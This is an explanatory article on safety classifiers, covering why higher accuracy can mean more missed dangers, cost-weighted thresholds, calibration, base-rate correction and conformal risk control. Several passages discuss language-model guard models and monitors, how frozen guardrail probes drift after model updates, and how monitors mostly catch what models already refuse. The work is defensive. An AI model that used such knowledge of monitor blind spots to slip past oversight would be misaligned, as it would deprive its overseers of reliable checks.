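# When a more accurate safety classifier makes the overall system less safe

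## Safety classifiers and their two kinds of error

A safety classifier is a program, or part of one, that sorts cases into dangerous and safe so that a larger system can block or escalate the dangerous ones. A more accurate classifier can make the system less safe because accuracy weights all errors equally, while a missed danger often does far more harm than a false alarm. In a test on images of skin lesions in *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026), a standard model made 297 errors, counting both missed dangers and false alarms, and a model trained with a cost-aware loss made 308. However, the standard model classified 121 dangerous lesions as harmless, compared with 56 for the cost-aware model.

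### Score, threshold and action

The classifier gives each case a score, usually an estimate of the probability that the case is dangerous, and the system flags the case if the score is above a threshold t. The flag leads to an action, such as software blocking a message, a robot braking or a nurse taking a second look. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most studies do not examine this reaction, although it has dangers of its own. Handing control back to a human driver is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast response, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway.

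A shield applies this scheme to an agent, a program or robot that chooses actions, by blocking or replacing any action it classifies as unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a probabilistic version, which computes the probability that an action leads to a violation and allows the action if that probability is below the threshold. Raising the threshold gives the agent more freedom. A triage tool sorts patients by urgency. It can under-triage, assigning a patient less urgency than the case warrants, or over-triage, assigning more. A guard model screens the text that goes into or comes out of a language model. Examples include Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which both appear in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026).

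### Counting the errors

A miss, or false negative, is a dangerous case that the classifier passes as safe. A false alarm, or false positive, is a safe case that it flags. The oldest well-known quarrel over how to count them concerns tornadoes. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured a tornado. Murphy (1996) pooled the results in *The Finley Affair*:

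| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley warned | 28 | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley did not warn | 23 (misses) | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts:

- The base rate π is the share of all cases that are in fact dangerous: 51 of 2,803, or 1.8%.
- The miss rate m is the share of dangerous cases that pass: 23 of 51, or 45%.
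- The false-alarm rate f is the share of safe cases that get a flag: 72 of 2,752, or 2.6%.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the forecaster got right: 2,708 of 2,803, or 96.6%.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of dangerous cases that get a flag: 28 of 51, or 55%. It equals 1 − m.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 28 of 100.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.37.

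Finley published the accuracy figures without comment. A forecaster who never warned of a tornado would have missed all 51 of them but, as G. K. Gilbert pointed out two months later, would still have been right 98.2% of the time.

This happens because the error rate is πm + (1 − π)f, which gives the miss rate m a weight of π, and π is tiny when danger is rare. Finley could have missed every tornado, with the same 72 false alarms, and lost only one percentage point of accuracy. The same thing happens in current systems. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that predict whether an action by a language-model agent will turn out to be risky. Accuracy was fairly high despite weak recall of the risky cases, because most of the recorded actions were harmless.

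What accuracy leaves out is the cost ratio r, the harm of one miss divided by the harm of one false alarm. If one false alarm is the unit of harm, the expected harm per case is

H = πmr + (1 − π)f.

At r = 1 this is the error rate, and accuracy is then a good guide. At r = 10 the standard skin-lesion model's errors cause 1,386 units of harm on its test set and the cost-aware model's cause 812, even though the standard model makes fewer errors. Whether accuracy and H rise together depends on π, r and how the two error rates change. But r may not be large. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose acceptable false-alarm rate is very low because interrupting the mission unnecessarily is so harmful.

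Each threshold t gives a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, which together are called the operating point. Lowering t turns some misses into correct flags and some correct passes into false alarms. *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that this may reduce overall accuracy. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, while a better classifier has a better curve. Comparing classifiers at different thresholds mixes these two effects. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) deals with this by setting each monitor's threshold so that it flags exactly as many harmless items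 as the language model refused, since any monitor catches more harmful items by flagging more items overall.

The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. If a classifier is calibrated, one in ten of the cases it scores at 10% is dangerous. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predicted from camera images whether simulated and real vehicles would stay safe. Recalibrating one network, which looked 30 steps ahead in a pole-balancing task, reduced the average gap between predicted and true probabilities from 0.74 to under 0.01. But calibration alone is not very useful. A forecaster who had given every district a 1.8% chance of a tornado on every occasion in 1884 would have been well calibrated, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone.

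### When "false positive" means the dangerous error

The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" depend on which class an author calls positive. Most authors choose danger. Mao and colleagues choose safety, so their false positive is a miss, an unsafe situation that the predictor calls safe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also treats safety as positive in its example of a car deciding whether it is safe to turn right. One paragraph of *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) uses both names for the same dangerous error.

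Swapping the positive and negative classes changes scores as well as names. F1 ignores correct decisions about the negative class, so Finley's forecasts score 0.37 when "tornado" is the positive class and 0.98 when "no tornado" is. A high F1 in a safety paper therefore means little unless the reader knows which class is positive. "Miss" and "false alarm" mean the same thing whichever class is called positive, so the text below uses them in place of each source's own terms.

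### Conservatism

Conservatism is a deliberate bias towards flagging, which accepts false alarms in order to avoid misses. A system that always warns never misses anything, as *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) observes, but such a system is easy to build and useless. Designers build the bias into either the threshold or the probability estimate.

A designer who adjusts the threshold leaves the scores unchanged and sets a low score for flagging. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the cost ratio determines how low. The designer can also start from a tolerable miss rate, δ. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses this method for a filter that checks a robot's planned actions. The method takes the scores of n held-out actions known to be unsafe and sets the threshold at the k-th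 lowest, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. With 99 unsafe actions and δ = 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new unsafe action from the same distribution then has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold, averaged over possible calibration sets.

The estimate itself can also be biased. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a safety critic, a learned model that estimates the probability that an action leads to failure, to overestimate that probability deliberately. An extra term in the training loss pushes the estimate up for actions that the robot's current policy is likely to produce and down for actions already in the stored data, and a weight controls the size of the push. The robot draws an action, checks whether the inflated estimate is below a threshold, and draws again if it is not. In five simulated control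 domains, this cut catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) achieves something similar by forecasting a high quantile of a safety measure. A higher quantile gives fewer misses and more false alarms.

Both methods can produce the same flags, but they affect how safely the next engineer can adjust the system. If the probabilities are calibrated, three in ten inputs that score 30% are harmful, and an engineer who learns that misses do more harm than expected can lower the threshold accordingly. If the probabilities are inflated, only one in ten of those inputs might be harmful. An engineer who doesn't know about the inflation and lowers the threshold because misses are harmful will adjust for the same harm twice. Correcting the probabilities without also lowering the threshold will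 remove the protection.

It also helps if people can measure and adjust how far a system leans toward one kind of error. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) examines a robot that must stop for people it sees through a single camera. An earlier laboratory study, with one participant, had no misses but raised false alarms in 65% of frames. The newer analysis shows that a rule that uses sideways position and ignores distance will produce this pattern whenever it locates people accurately from side to side. An explicit safety margin is the better way to be cautious when the position estimate is good, because it is adjustable and shrinks as the estimate improves, but with a poor estimate it mostly adds false stops.

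A classifier may flag heavily by accident rather than because someone chose to make it conservative. For instance, it may overestimate risk because half the cases in its training data were dangerous, while only one in a hundred is dangerous where it is now used. (Such a change in the base rate is called label shift.) The overestimate still prevents misses, so a later correction that makes the classifier more accurate can let those misses back in.

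The classifier may also be inaccurate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested language models as monitors that look for errors in written reasoning. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, flagged 94.5% of the texts. It caught 97% of the faulty texts but passed only 8% of the sound ones, and its AUC was 0.473, slightly worse than chance. A ranking by recall alone would have put it first. A guaranteed miss rate can also hide inaccuracy. Mootz and colleagues point out that, under their method, a worse classifier keeps the same bound on misses but typically refuses more safe actions. They call a filter that refuses many safe actions conservative, whatever the cause. Here, conservatism means a low tolerance for misses, and the extra refusals that a weak classifier needs to meet that tolerance count as inaccuracy.

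### What "less safe" means

A change makes a system less safe if it raises the expected harm from the whole system in use. The formula for H is the simplest way to express this. It assumes that all misses do equal harm, and that all false alarms do equal harm but less than misses. In real systems, the harm varies from one error to another. Ferreira and colleagues contrast a perception system's failure to see a pedestrian with its mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which may not change the vehicle's behaviour at all.

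False alarms also count toward the overall risk, and some are dangerous in themselves. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) describes a car that brakes hard at high speed for a nonexistent danger while another car is behind it. *KnowSafe* (2023) measured the effect of false alarms in simulated artificial pancreases, devices that dose insulin automatically. In 11,095 simulations without any hazard, one learned safety system intervened in 96.9% and produced new hazards at a rate of 21.3%. A rule-based system gave twice as many false alarms as another learned system but created far fewer new hazards because its interventions were milder. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends largely on how the system responds. When the response is drastic, reducing false alarms can improve safety more than reducing missed hazards.

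Adding a check does not guarantee that the whole system becomes safer. Zhao and colleagues used a guardrail to block actions predicted to have bad consequences. For an agent running on GPT-5.6-Terra, adherence to safety rules in digital office work rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100. But in simulated household tasks, the share of confirmed safe successes fell from 27.5% to 26%, and the action-weighted failure rate more than doubled, from 6.1% to 12.7%.

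A more accurate classifier can raise expected harm by missing more danger among the same inputs, as happens if a hospital replaces the cost-aware skin-lesion model with the standard one. It can also miss the same number of cases overall but more of one kind and fewer of another. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) studies an automatic check in gallbladder surgery that confirms, before the surgeon places the first clip, that the anatomy is clearly in view. A miss is a confirmation that a majority of a three-expert panel would reject. Xiang and colleagues prove, under a model of how the panel votes, that if the average miss rate stays fixed while the recogniser improves, misses rise or stay level on disputed videos (where one of the three experts would have confirmed) and fall or stay level on clear-cut ones. In their test, the usual calibration, which aimed at a 10% miss rate,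 passed 8 of 39 disputed videos. They call this "more accurate, less safe". It raises expected harm only if a miss on a disputed video does more damage than a miss on a clear-cut one, which they expressly do not assume.

Harm can also rise because the inputs change. An agent that learns with a shield in place ends up in different situations from those in which engineers tested the shield, and people who want a forbidden answer rephrase their requests. Mootz and colleagues' 5% guarantee holds only if the hazards in use come from the same distribution as those in the calibration set. For language models, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that monitors, like the models, respond strongly to explicit wording. A monitor can therefore have high recall on a benchmark but add little protection against the requests the model would answer.

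Finally, people adjust their behavior and other safeguards in response to the classifier. False alarms erode confidence in a safety system, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, and an operator who no longer trusts the alarm will ignore true ones too. Higher accuracy should help with that, but it can also lead a surgeon to look less carefully when the classifier signals that it is safe to proceed, or a manager to remove a second check that seems redundant. Each remaining miss is then more likely to cause an injury.

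## How accuracy can rise while misses rise

Suppose an engineer changes a classifier, or only its threshold, so that it raises fewer false alarms but misses more danger. The miss rate goes up by Δm and the false-alarm rate goes down by Δf. The error rate, πm + (1 − π)f, then changes by πΔm − (1 − π)Δf. The expected harm, rπm + (1 − π)f, changes by rπΔm − (1 − π)Δf. The sign of each change depends on the number of false alarms removed per added miss:

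R = (1 − π)Δf / (πΔm).

Dividing both changes by πΔm leaves 1 − R for the error rate and r − R for the harm. Accuracy therefore rises when R > 1, and harm rises when R < r. Both happen together exactly when

1 < R < r.

The change has to remove more than one false alarm per added miss, but fewer than r. No change can do this at r = 1, and the range widens as r grows. In the skin-lesion test described earlier, the standard model raised 76 fewer false alarms than the cost-aware model and missed 65 more dangerous lesions, so R is about 1.2. The standard model therefore does more harm if a miss is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

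### Two monitors

Take 10,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous, and compare two monitors with a classifier that never flags anything:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses (of 100) | 2 | 30 | 100 |
| False alarms (of 9,900) | 990 | 99 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 90.1% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Harm at r = 100 | 1,190 | 3,099 | 10,000 |
| Harm at r = 10 | 1,010 | 399 | 1,000 |

Replacing A with B removes 891 false alarms and adds 28 misses, so R is about 32. B is more accurate, but it does more than twice as much harm as A if a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is only 10 times as harmful, B does less harm than A.

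The classifier that never flags is the most accurate of the three, just as never forecasting a tornado would have been more accurate than Finley's forecasts. At r = 10 it also causes slightly less harm than monitor A, so a team that chose A because it misses almost nothing would have done slightly better with no monitor.

R also depends on the base rate. On a test set where half the cases are dangerous, the same miss and false-alarm rates give A an accuracy of 94% and B only 84.5%. A can therefore be more accurate than B on a benchmark but less accurate on real traffic, even though neither monitor has changed. Flores, Smith and colleagues warn in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) that comparing accuracies across samples with different base rates is generally not meaningful. At r = 100, B is more accurate and more harmful than A at any base rate between about 0.3% and 24%.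 Below that range, B's extra misses are too few to outweigh the false alarms it avoids, and above it, A is both more accurate and safer.

### One curve or two

We can't tell from these figures whether A and B are different classifiers. B could be A with a higher threshold, with both operating points on the same ROC curve. Accuracy would then have risen by more than eight percentage points with no improvement in the ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones. Or B could be a new model with a better curve and a badly chosen threshold. *REALIS* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, includes an example of good ranking with a bad threshold. On one test set, the detector LASTED had an AUC of 0.81 but a recall of only 12% at the default threshold of 0.5, because almost all images, real and generated, scored below it.

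Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, compare points on the ROC plot using straight lines of equal expected harm. Each line has slope (1 − π)/(rπ), and any two points on the same line satisfy R = r. Lines further up and to the left mean less harm. The line from B up to A has a slope of 3.1. At r = 100 the equal-harm lines have a slope of 0.99, which is shallower, so A causes less expected harm than B. At r = 10 their slope is 9.9, which is steeper, so A causes more. The best threshold on any curve is at the point where the highest equal-harm line touches it.

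### Resetting the threshold

The obvious objection is that none of this counts against better classifiers. If the new classifier ranks cases better but misses too many, someone can lower its threshold. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The new classifier's ROC curve is nowhere below the old one's.
2. Someone resets the threshold after the change.
3. The inputs stay the same.

Expected harm need not rise. Because the new classifier's curve is nowhere below the old one's, the new classifier has a threshold at which neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate is higher than before. Harm increases with both rates, so it is no higher at that threshold, whatever r and π are. It may be lower at the best threshold.

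Ratigan and Cowen (2024), in *The VOROS*, call this relation between curves dominance. It is connected to the statistician David Blackwell's more general way of comparing sources of information. According to *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026), if one test's ROC curve dominates another's, adding noise to the better test's results can reproduce the worse test's results. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) explains that the better test then supports decisions that are at least as good for every set of payoffs. Without dominance, which test is better depends on the decision. The dominance result assumes there are only two states, here dangerous and safe. If some misses do more harm than others, a classifier with a dominating curve can still miss more of the worst cases.

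The objection is correct when its three premises hold. If B comes from a classifier whose curve dominates A's, the extra harm comes from the threshold. But none of the three premises follows from higher accuracy.

#### When the curves cross

A classifier can have higher accuracy and a higher AUC than another and still be worse at some thresholds. Provost and Fawcett describe two ways of ranking 100 cases, half of them positive (here, dangerous). One puts 20 of the dangerous cases at the top, the other puts 20 of the safe cases at the bottom, and both order the rest at random. The first is better for a system that flags fewer than 50 cases, and the second for one that flags more.

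A small change to this example defeats the objection. Suppose the first ranking recognises 25 dangerous cases instead of 20. It now has the higher AUC, 0.75 against 0.70, and the higher best accuracy, 75% against 70%. If r = 10 and each ranking gets the threshold that minimises its expected harm, the first flags everything, which causes 50 false alarms. The second flags everything except the 20 cases it recognises as safe, which causes 30. Neither misses anything, so the expected harm is 50 units for the more accurate ranking and 30 for the other. No threshold closes the gap, because avoiding false alarms without adding misses requires recognising safe cases, and the first ranking only recognises obvious dangers.

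Ratigan and Cowen fitted two simple models to credit-card fraud data, with AUCs of 0.853 and 0.795, and compared them at their best thresholds. They found that which model costs less depends on the fraud rate and on how much more a miss costs than a false alarm. Their dividing line implies that the model with the lower AUC costs less once a miss costs about 360 times as much as a false alarm if 1% of transactions are fraudulent, or about 3,600 times as much if 0.1% are. Ratigan and Cowen recommend the lower-AUC model for fraud rates from 0.1% to 1% and cost ratios from 500 to 5,000. That range is too broad, because at a fraud rate of 0.1% the model costs less only when the ratio is above about 3,600.

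ROC curves can also cross in safety detection. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) had language models classify text as safe or unsafe, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, reasoning raised average accuracy from 80.5% to 81.8% and AUC from 0.879 to 0.882. But with false alarms limited to 1%, recall fell from 36.1% to 24.1%. A service with that limit would miss 12 more of every 100 unsafe texts if it used reasoning, and it couldn't recover them by changing the threshold without exceeding the limit. With the limit at 15%, recall was 78.1% with or without reasoning.

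The difference in AUC there is tiny. The pattern is clearer for Lynx-8B, a model that checks whether an answer agrees with its source documents:

| Lynx-8B | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.9% | 83.0% |
| AUC | 0.843 | 0.876 |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| Recall at 15% false alarms | 71.6% | 77.9% |

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. Reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1, even when the model is wrong. In one example, a model gave a harmless text a 9% chance of being unsafe at first and 99% by the end of its reasoning. A threshold strict enough to exclude such false alarms also excludes many correct flags.

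In another of their tests, reasoning raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Llama model from 76.9% to 80.6%, but only at the default threshold of 0.5. The model's AUC fell from 0.884 to 0.855, and its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 40.0% to 13.8%.

How often one curve dominates depends on what is being compared. Provost and Fawcett cite a study of six learning methods on six medical data sets, in which no method dominated all the others on any data set. In their own study, which used different methods, one method dominated all the others in only one of ten domains. But dominating every other method is harder than dominating one. On a breast-cancer data set, Ratigan and Cowen found that logistic regression and a random forest both dominated a third method, but the curves of those two crossed each other.

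A good repair for crossing curves is to keep both classifiers. Provost and Fawcett prove that a hybrid, which uses whichever available classifier and threshold is best for the current costs and base rate, has the lowest expected cost under all conditions. The team still has to know roughly what the costs and base rate are. Chegini and colleagues tried a simpler method, averaging the scores from the two modes. For the Qwen model, this gave 82.2% accuracy, higher than either mode alone, and 33.0% recall at 1% false alarms, which recovers most of the lost recall.

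#### When nobody resets the threshold

A threshold can become wrong even if no one changes it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag about 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model but kept the same probe and threshold.

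When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false-alarm rate fell by about 95% and recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. If 1% of prompts were harmful, the update would remove about 94 false alarms per 10,000 prompts and add about 37 misses, or 2.5 false alarms removed per added miss (R = 2.5). Accuracy would rise from about 98.7% to 99.3%, but the system would do more harm overall if a miss were more than 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm (r > 2.5).

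This was the only one of 18 tests in which the false-alarm rate fell by half or more. In ten others it at least doubled, and recall also rose. At a low base rate, those ten updates make the probe less accurate but may make it safer. A threshold that nobody rechecks can therefore drift in either direction, and a check based on AUC detected none of the changes.

The remedy is to reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, which requires no new labels. In all nine tests in the first phase of the study, this brought the false-alarm rate back to its target. But whoever sets the threshold has to know that the model has changed. OpenAI, which offers developers a moderation model, states in its guide that it plans to upgrade the model continuously and that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. Developers who use the scores are therefore responsible for resetting the threshold.

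The assumption that inputs stay fixed can also fail. An agent or a user may behave differently once the classifier changes, and the old curves then no longer describe the cases the system receives.

### Do false alarms count as a loss of safety?

Whether A or B is better depends on whether r is above or below 32, and r depends on what counts as harm from a false alarm. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) treats a mistaken diagnosis of pneumonia as an inconvenience and a missed one as a possible threat to life. It uses 99 to 1 as an illustrative ratio, at which B is worse than A. Chegini and colleagues are concerned with blocked queries and users who leave the service, which are real problems but not injuries.

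If only injuries count, and false alarms never cause any, r is infinite. Every added miss then makes the system less safe, however many false alarms disappear. By this measure B is less safe than A, but A is also less safe than a monitor that flags everything. Few people would want to install that monitor, so safety in this narrow sense can't be the only aim.

It helps to compare a miss with a false alarm using two ratios, one that counts only the physical harm of a false alarm and one that also counts inconvenience. Suppose a miss does 100 units of harm, while a false alarm does 1 unit of physical harm and wastes time equivalent to another 3 units. The ratio is 100 for physical harm alone and 25 with wasted time included. Since R is 32, replacing A with B makes the system less safe but reduces the combined total of harm and wasted time. A team could reasonably choose B on those figures,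 but it should not describe the change as a safety improvement.

When false alarms cause injuries, as with sudden braking on a motorway, the safety ratio should include them. If a false alarm does more harm than a miss, r is below 1, and a change that catches more danger can raise both accuracy and total harm. This happens when the change adds, on average, more than r but less than one false alarm for each miss it removes.

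False alarms can also reduce safety indirectly, by using up reviewers' time. A produces 1,088 flags, of which 98 are correct, and B produces 169, of which 70 are correct. Suppose reviewers have time for 200 flags, pick them at random and let the rest through. They find about 18 dangerous cases with A and all 70 that B flags. B is then much safer, whatever r is, and A becomes safer only if reviewers can check more than about 777 flags. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports a similar effect for guards that refer an agent's actions to a person. At all three levels of reviewer capacity it considers, the least danger got through when the guard referred only some of the actions.

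Reviewers who start with the highest scores avoid this problem if A and B are the same classifier at different thresholds, because B's flags are then at the top of A's list. With two different classifiers, the order of the highest-scoring cases matters most, and AUC is a poor guide to it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares two models with AUCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471 for a team that sees a million cases a month, 1% of them positive. At the smallest review capacity, the model with the higher AUC catches fewer positive cases.

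## Choosing a threshold when a miss costs more than a false alarm

To find the threshold that does the least harm, compare the two things the system can do with a single case. Let p be the probability that the case is dangerous, and let one false alarm be the unit of harm, as before. If the system passes the case, the expected harm is rp. If it flags the case, the expected harm is 1 − p, because a flag only does harm when the case is safe. Flagging is at least as good as passing when 1 − p ≤ rp, which rearranges to

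p ≥ 1/(1 + r).

If a miss does r times as much harm as a false alarm, the system should flag a case when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 50% at r = 1, 10% at r = 9 and 1% at r = 99. At r = 99, a case right at the threshold is 99% likely to be safe, so a system that minimises harm will raise many false alarms by design.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought the rule into medicine in 1975, when they considered a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who might have a disease. In their model, as Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi explain in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, the benefit is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. The cost is how much worse off a patient without the disease is for having been treated. The cost ratio r is the benefit divided by the cost.

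These definitions matter because a correct flag rarely prevents all the harm. *Clinical decision theory* (Habbema, 1995) gives the example of a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. An untreated clot kills 10% of patients in the short term and a treated one kills 2%, while anticoagulants kill 1% of patients who have no clot. A miss therefore adds 8 percentage points of risk rather than 10, and a false alarm adds 1, so r is 8. The doctor should treat if the probability of a clot is above 1/9, or 11.1%.

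*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the standard reference in machine learning, derives the threshold for any table of costs with two classes, including costs that differ from case to case. In one example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a genuine one. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a genuine one earns 2% of it. The bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15%. For a $1,000 payment the threshold is about 4%, so the bank should refuse the payment even if it is 95% likely to be genuine.

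### Why the probabilities have to be right

The formula applies to the true probability of danger, which a classifier's score may not match. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (Jakaite and Schetinin, 2026) gives a small example about detecting osteoarthritis. A false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 2, so the threshold is one third. Three equally large groups of patients have true risks of 15%, 40% and 75%. With correct probabilities, the system flags the second and third groups, and the expected harm is 0.383 units per patient. A threshold of 50% would flag only the third group and raise the expected harm to 0.450.

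Now suppose the model is overconfident, so its probabilities are too far from 50%. In the example, it cubes the odds. A true risk of 40% means odds of 2 to 3, which become 8 to 27, or a probability of 22.9%. That is below the threshold of one third, so the system passes the whole group and the harm rises back to 0.450, even though the threshold is correct.

Accuracy at the default 50% threshold would not reveal this problem, because cubing the odds leaves 50% where it is and so changes no decisions there. Cubing also keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. The damage appears only when the team moves the threshold away from 50%, and it grows as the cost ratio rises. With the same overconfidence and r = 99, a threshold of 1% would pass every case with a true risk below about 18%.

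The team can recalibrate the scores or move the threshold to compensate. The overconfident model gives a score of one ninth when the true risk is one third, so a threshold of 11% on its scores restores the right decisions. Elkan recommends adjusting the threshold empirically for naive Bayes, a simple type of classifier whose scores tend to be too extreme but in the right order. Flores and colleagues point out that a classifier calibrated only at the threshold can still support the best decisions there. If the costs or the base rate may change, the classifier needs to be calibrated at every threshold the team might use.

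### Correcting for a new base rate

A calibrated classifier loses its calibration when the base rate changes. If the old and new base rates are known, a short formula repairs it. Write each probability as odds, p/(1 − p). If the base rate was π in the training data and is π′ where the system is now used, then

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)].

Suppose half of the training cases were dangerous, but only 1% of cases in use are. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The formula divides these odds by 99, which gives 1 to 11, or a probability of 8.3%. At r = 9 the threshold is 10%, so the system should pass this case even though its original score was 90%.

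A correction like this can cause more misses. In the same example, a threshold of 50% on the uncorrected scores flags every case with a true risk of at least 1%, which is the right cutoff for r = 99. If an engineer corrects the probabilities but leaves the threshold at 50%, the system flags only cases with a true risk of at least 50%, which is the right cutoff for r = 1. Accuracy rises, but expected harm also rises if a miss really is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 1% at the same time would have kept every decision the same.

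Elkan proves an equivalent formula, assuming that the proportions of dangerous and safe cases have changed but that each kind looks the same as before. Flores and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable in many clinical settings, where the observations reflect an underlying condition that is more common in some populations than in others. The formula doesn't help if the dangerous cases themselves change, for instance because attackers have found new ways to phrase a request.

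### Setting a ceiling on the miss rate

A designer who doesn't want to state a cost ratio can state a tolerable miss rate instead. This approach is called Neyman–Pearson classification. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes the version for misses, in which the designer considers only classifiers with a miss rate of at most δ and chooses the one with the fewest false alarms.

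The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the best classifier if the probabilities are known. For each case, this classifier computes how much more likely the observations would be if the case were dangerous than if it were safe. It flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratios, with the cut-off lowered until the miss rate has fallen to δ. Since p rises with the likelihood ratio, this is equivalent to a threshold on p. The ceiling and the cost formula therefore give the same kind of rule and differ only in where they set the threshold.

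The miss-rate ceiling and the cost formula react differently to change, though. If the base rate rises from 1% to 10%, a system held at a 5% miss rate goes from 5 misses per 10,000 cases to 50. The cost formula would flag a larger share of the dangerous cases, because p goes up for every case. If the classifier improves, a designer who keeps the miss rate at the ceiling will raise the threshold and take the whole improvement as fewer false alarms, so the more accurate system will miss as many dangerous cases as before.

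A ceiling also has to be checked against data, because the same score can mean different things in different models. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, compared two detectors that work from camera images. At a threshold of 0.5, the first missed 17.3% of the images that contained fire or smoke and the second missed 8.4%. To keep misses to 5%, the first needed a threshold of about 0.28 and the second about 0.42.

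Trying several thresholds on held-out dangerous cases and keeping the highest that stays within the ceiling gives slightly too many misses. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) attributes this to chance fluctuations in the held-out error. Suppose a team has 100 dangerous cases and picks a threshold that misses exactly five. A new dangerous case is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking by classifier score, and six of those places are below the threshold, so the average miss rate is 5.9%.

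### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, correct for this by counting the new case in advance. Applied to misses, their procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside n dangerous cases that the classifier did not see in training.
2. Choose a ceiling δ. At any given threshold, a case has a loss of 1 if the system passes it and 0 if the system flags it.
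3. For each threshold, add up the losses, add 1 for the new case as if the system were certain to miss it, and divide by n + 1.
4. Use the highest threshold at which the result is no more than δ.

With 100 held-out cases and a 5% ceiling, this allows four misses instead of five, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score, as in Mootz and colleagues' method for robots. The average miss rate is then at most 5 in 101, just under 5%. The calculation needs no assumptions about how the classifier works or how good it is, but the new case must be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every order of the 101 cases is equally likely. This is true when all of them are random draws from the same source.

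The loss can also be a fraction. In a test on images of polyps in the gut, Angelopoulos and colleagues defined the loss as the share of polyp pixels that the system failed to mark. With a ceiling of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

However, the loss must never increase as the threshold falls. Misses meet this condition, but total harm does not, because a lower threshold adds false alarms. If the condition isn't met, the expected loss can end up close to its maximum whatever the ceiling. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the method can still work if the calibration sample is large enough relative to the number of candidate thresholds. Most teams can use conformal risk control to enforce a ceiling on misses, but not to find the threshold that minimises H.

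#### An average guarantee

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and the team has only one. With 100 dangerous cases and the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, there is a 44% chance that the system's true miss rate is above 5%. A stricter method, which *Imbalanced classification* (2020) calls the umbrella algorithm, chooses the threshold so that the true rate is below the ceiling with high probability. For 95% confidence, it would allow only one miss in the 100 cases. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes risk-controlling prediction sets, which give a similar guarantee for more general losses. The stricter guarantee is more relevant if one system will be in use for years, but it causes more false alarms or requires a larger number of dangerous cases for calibration.

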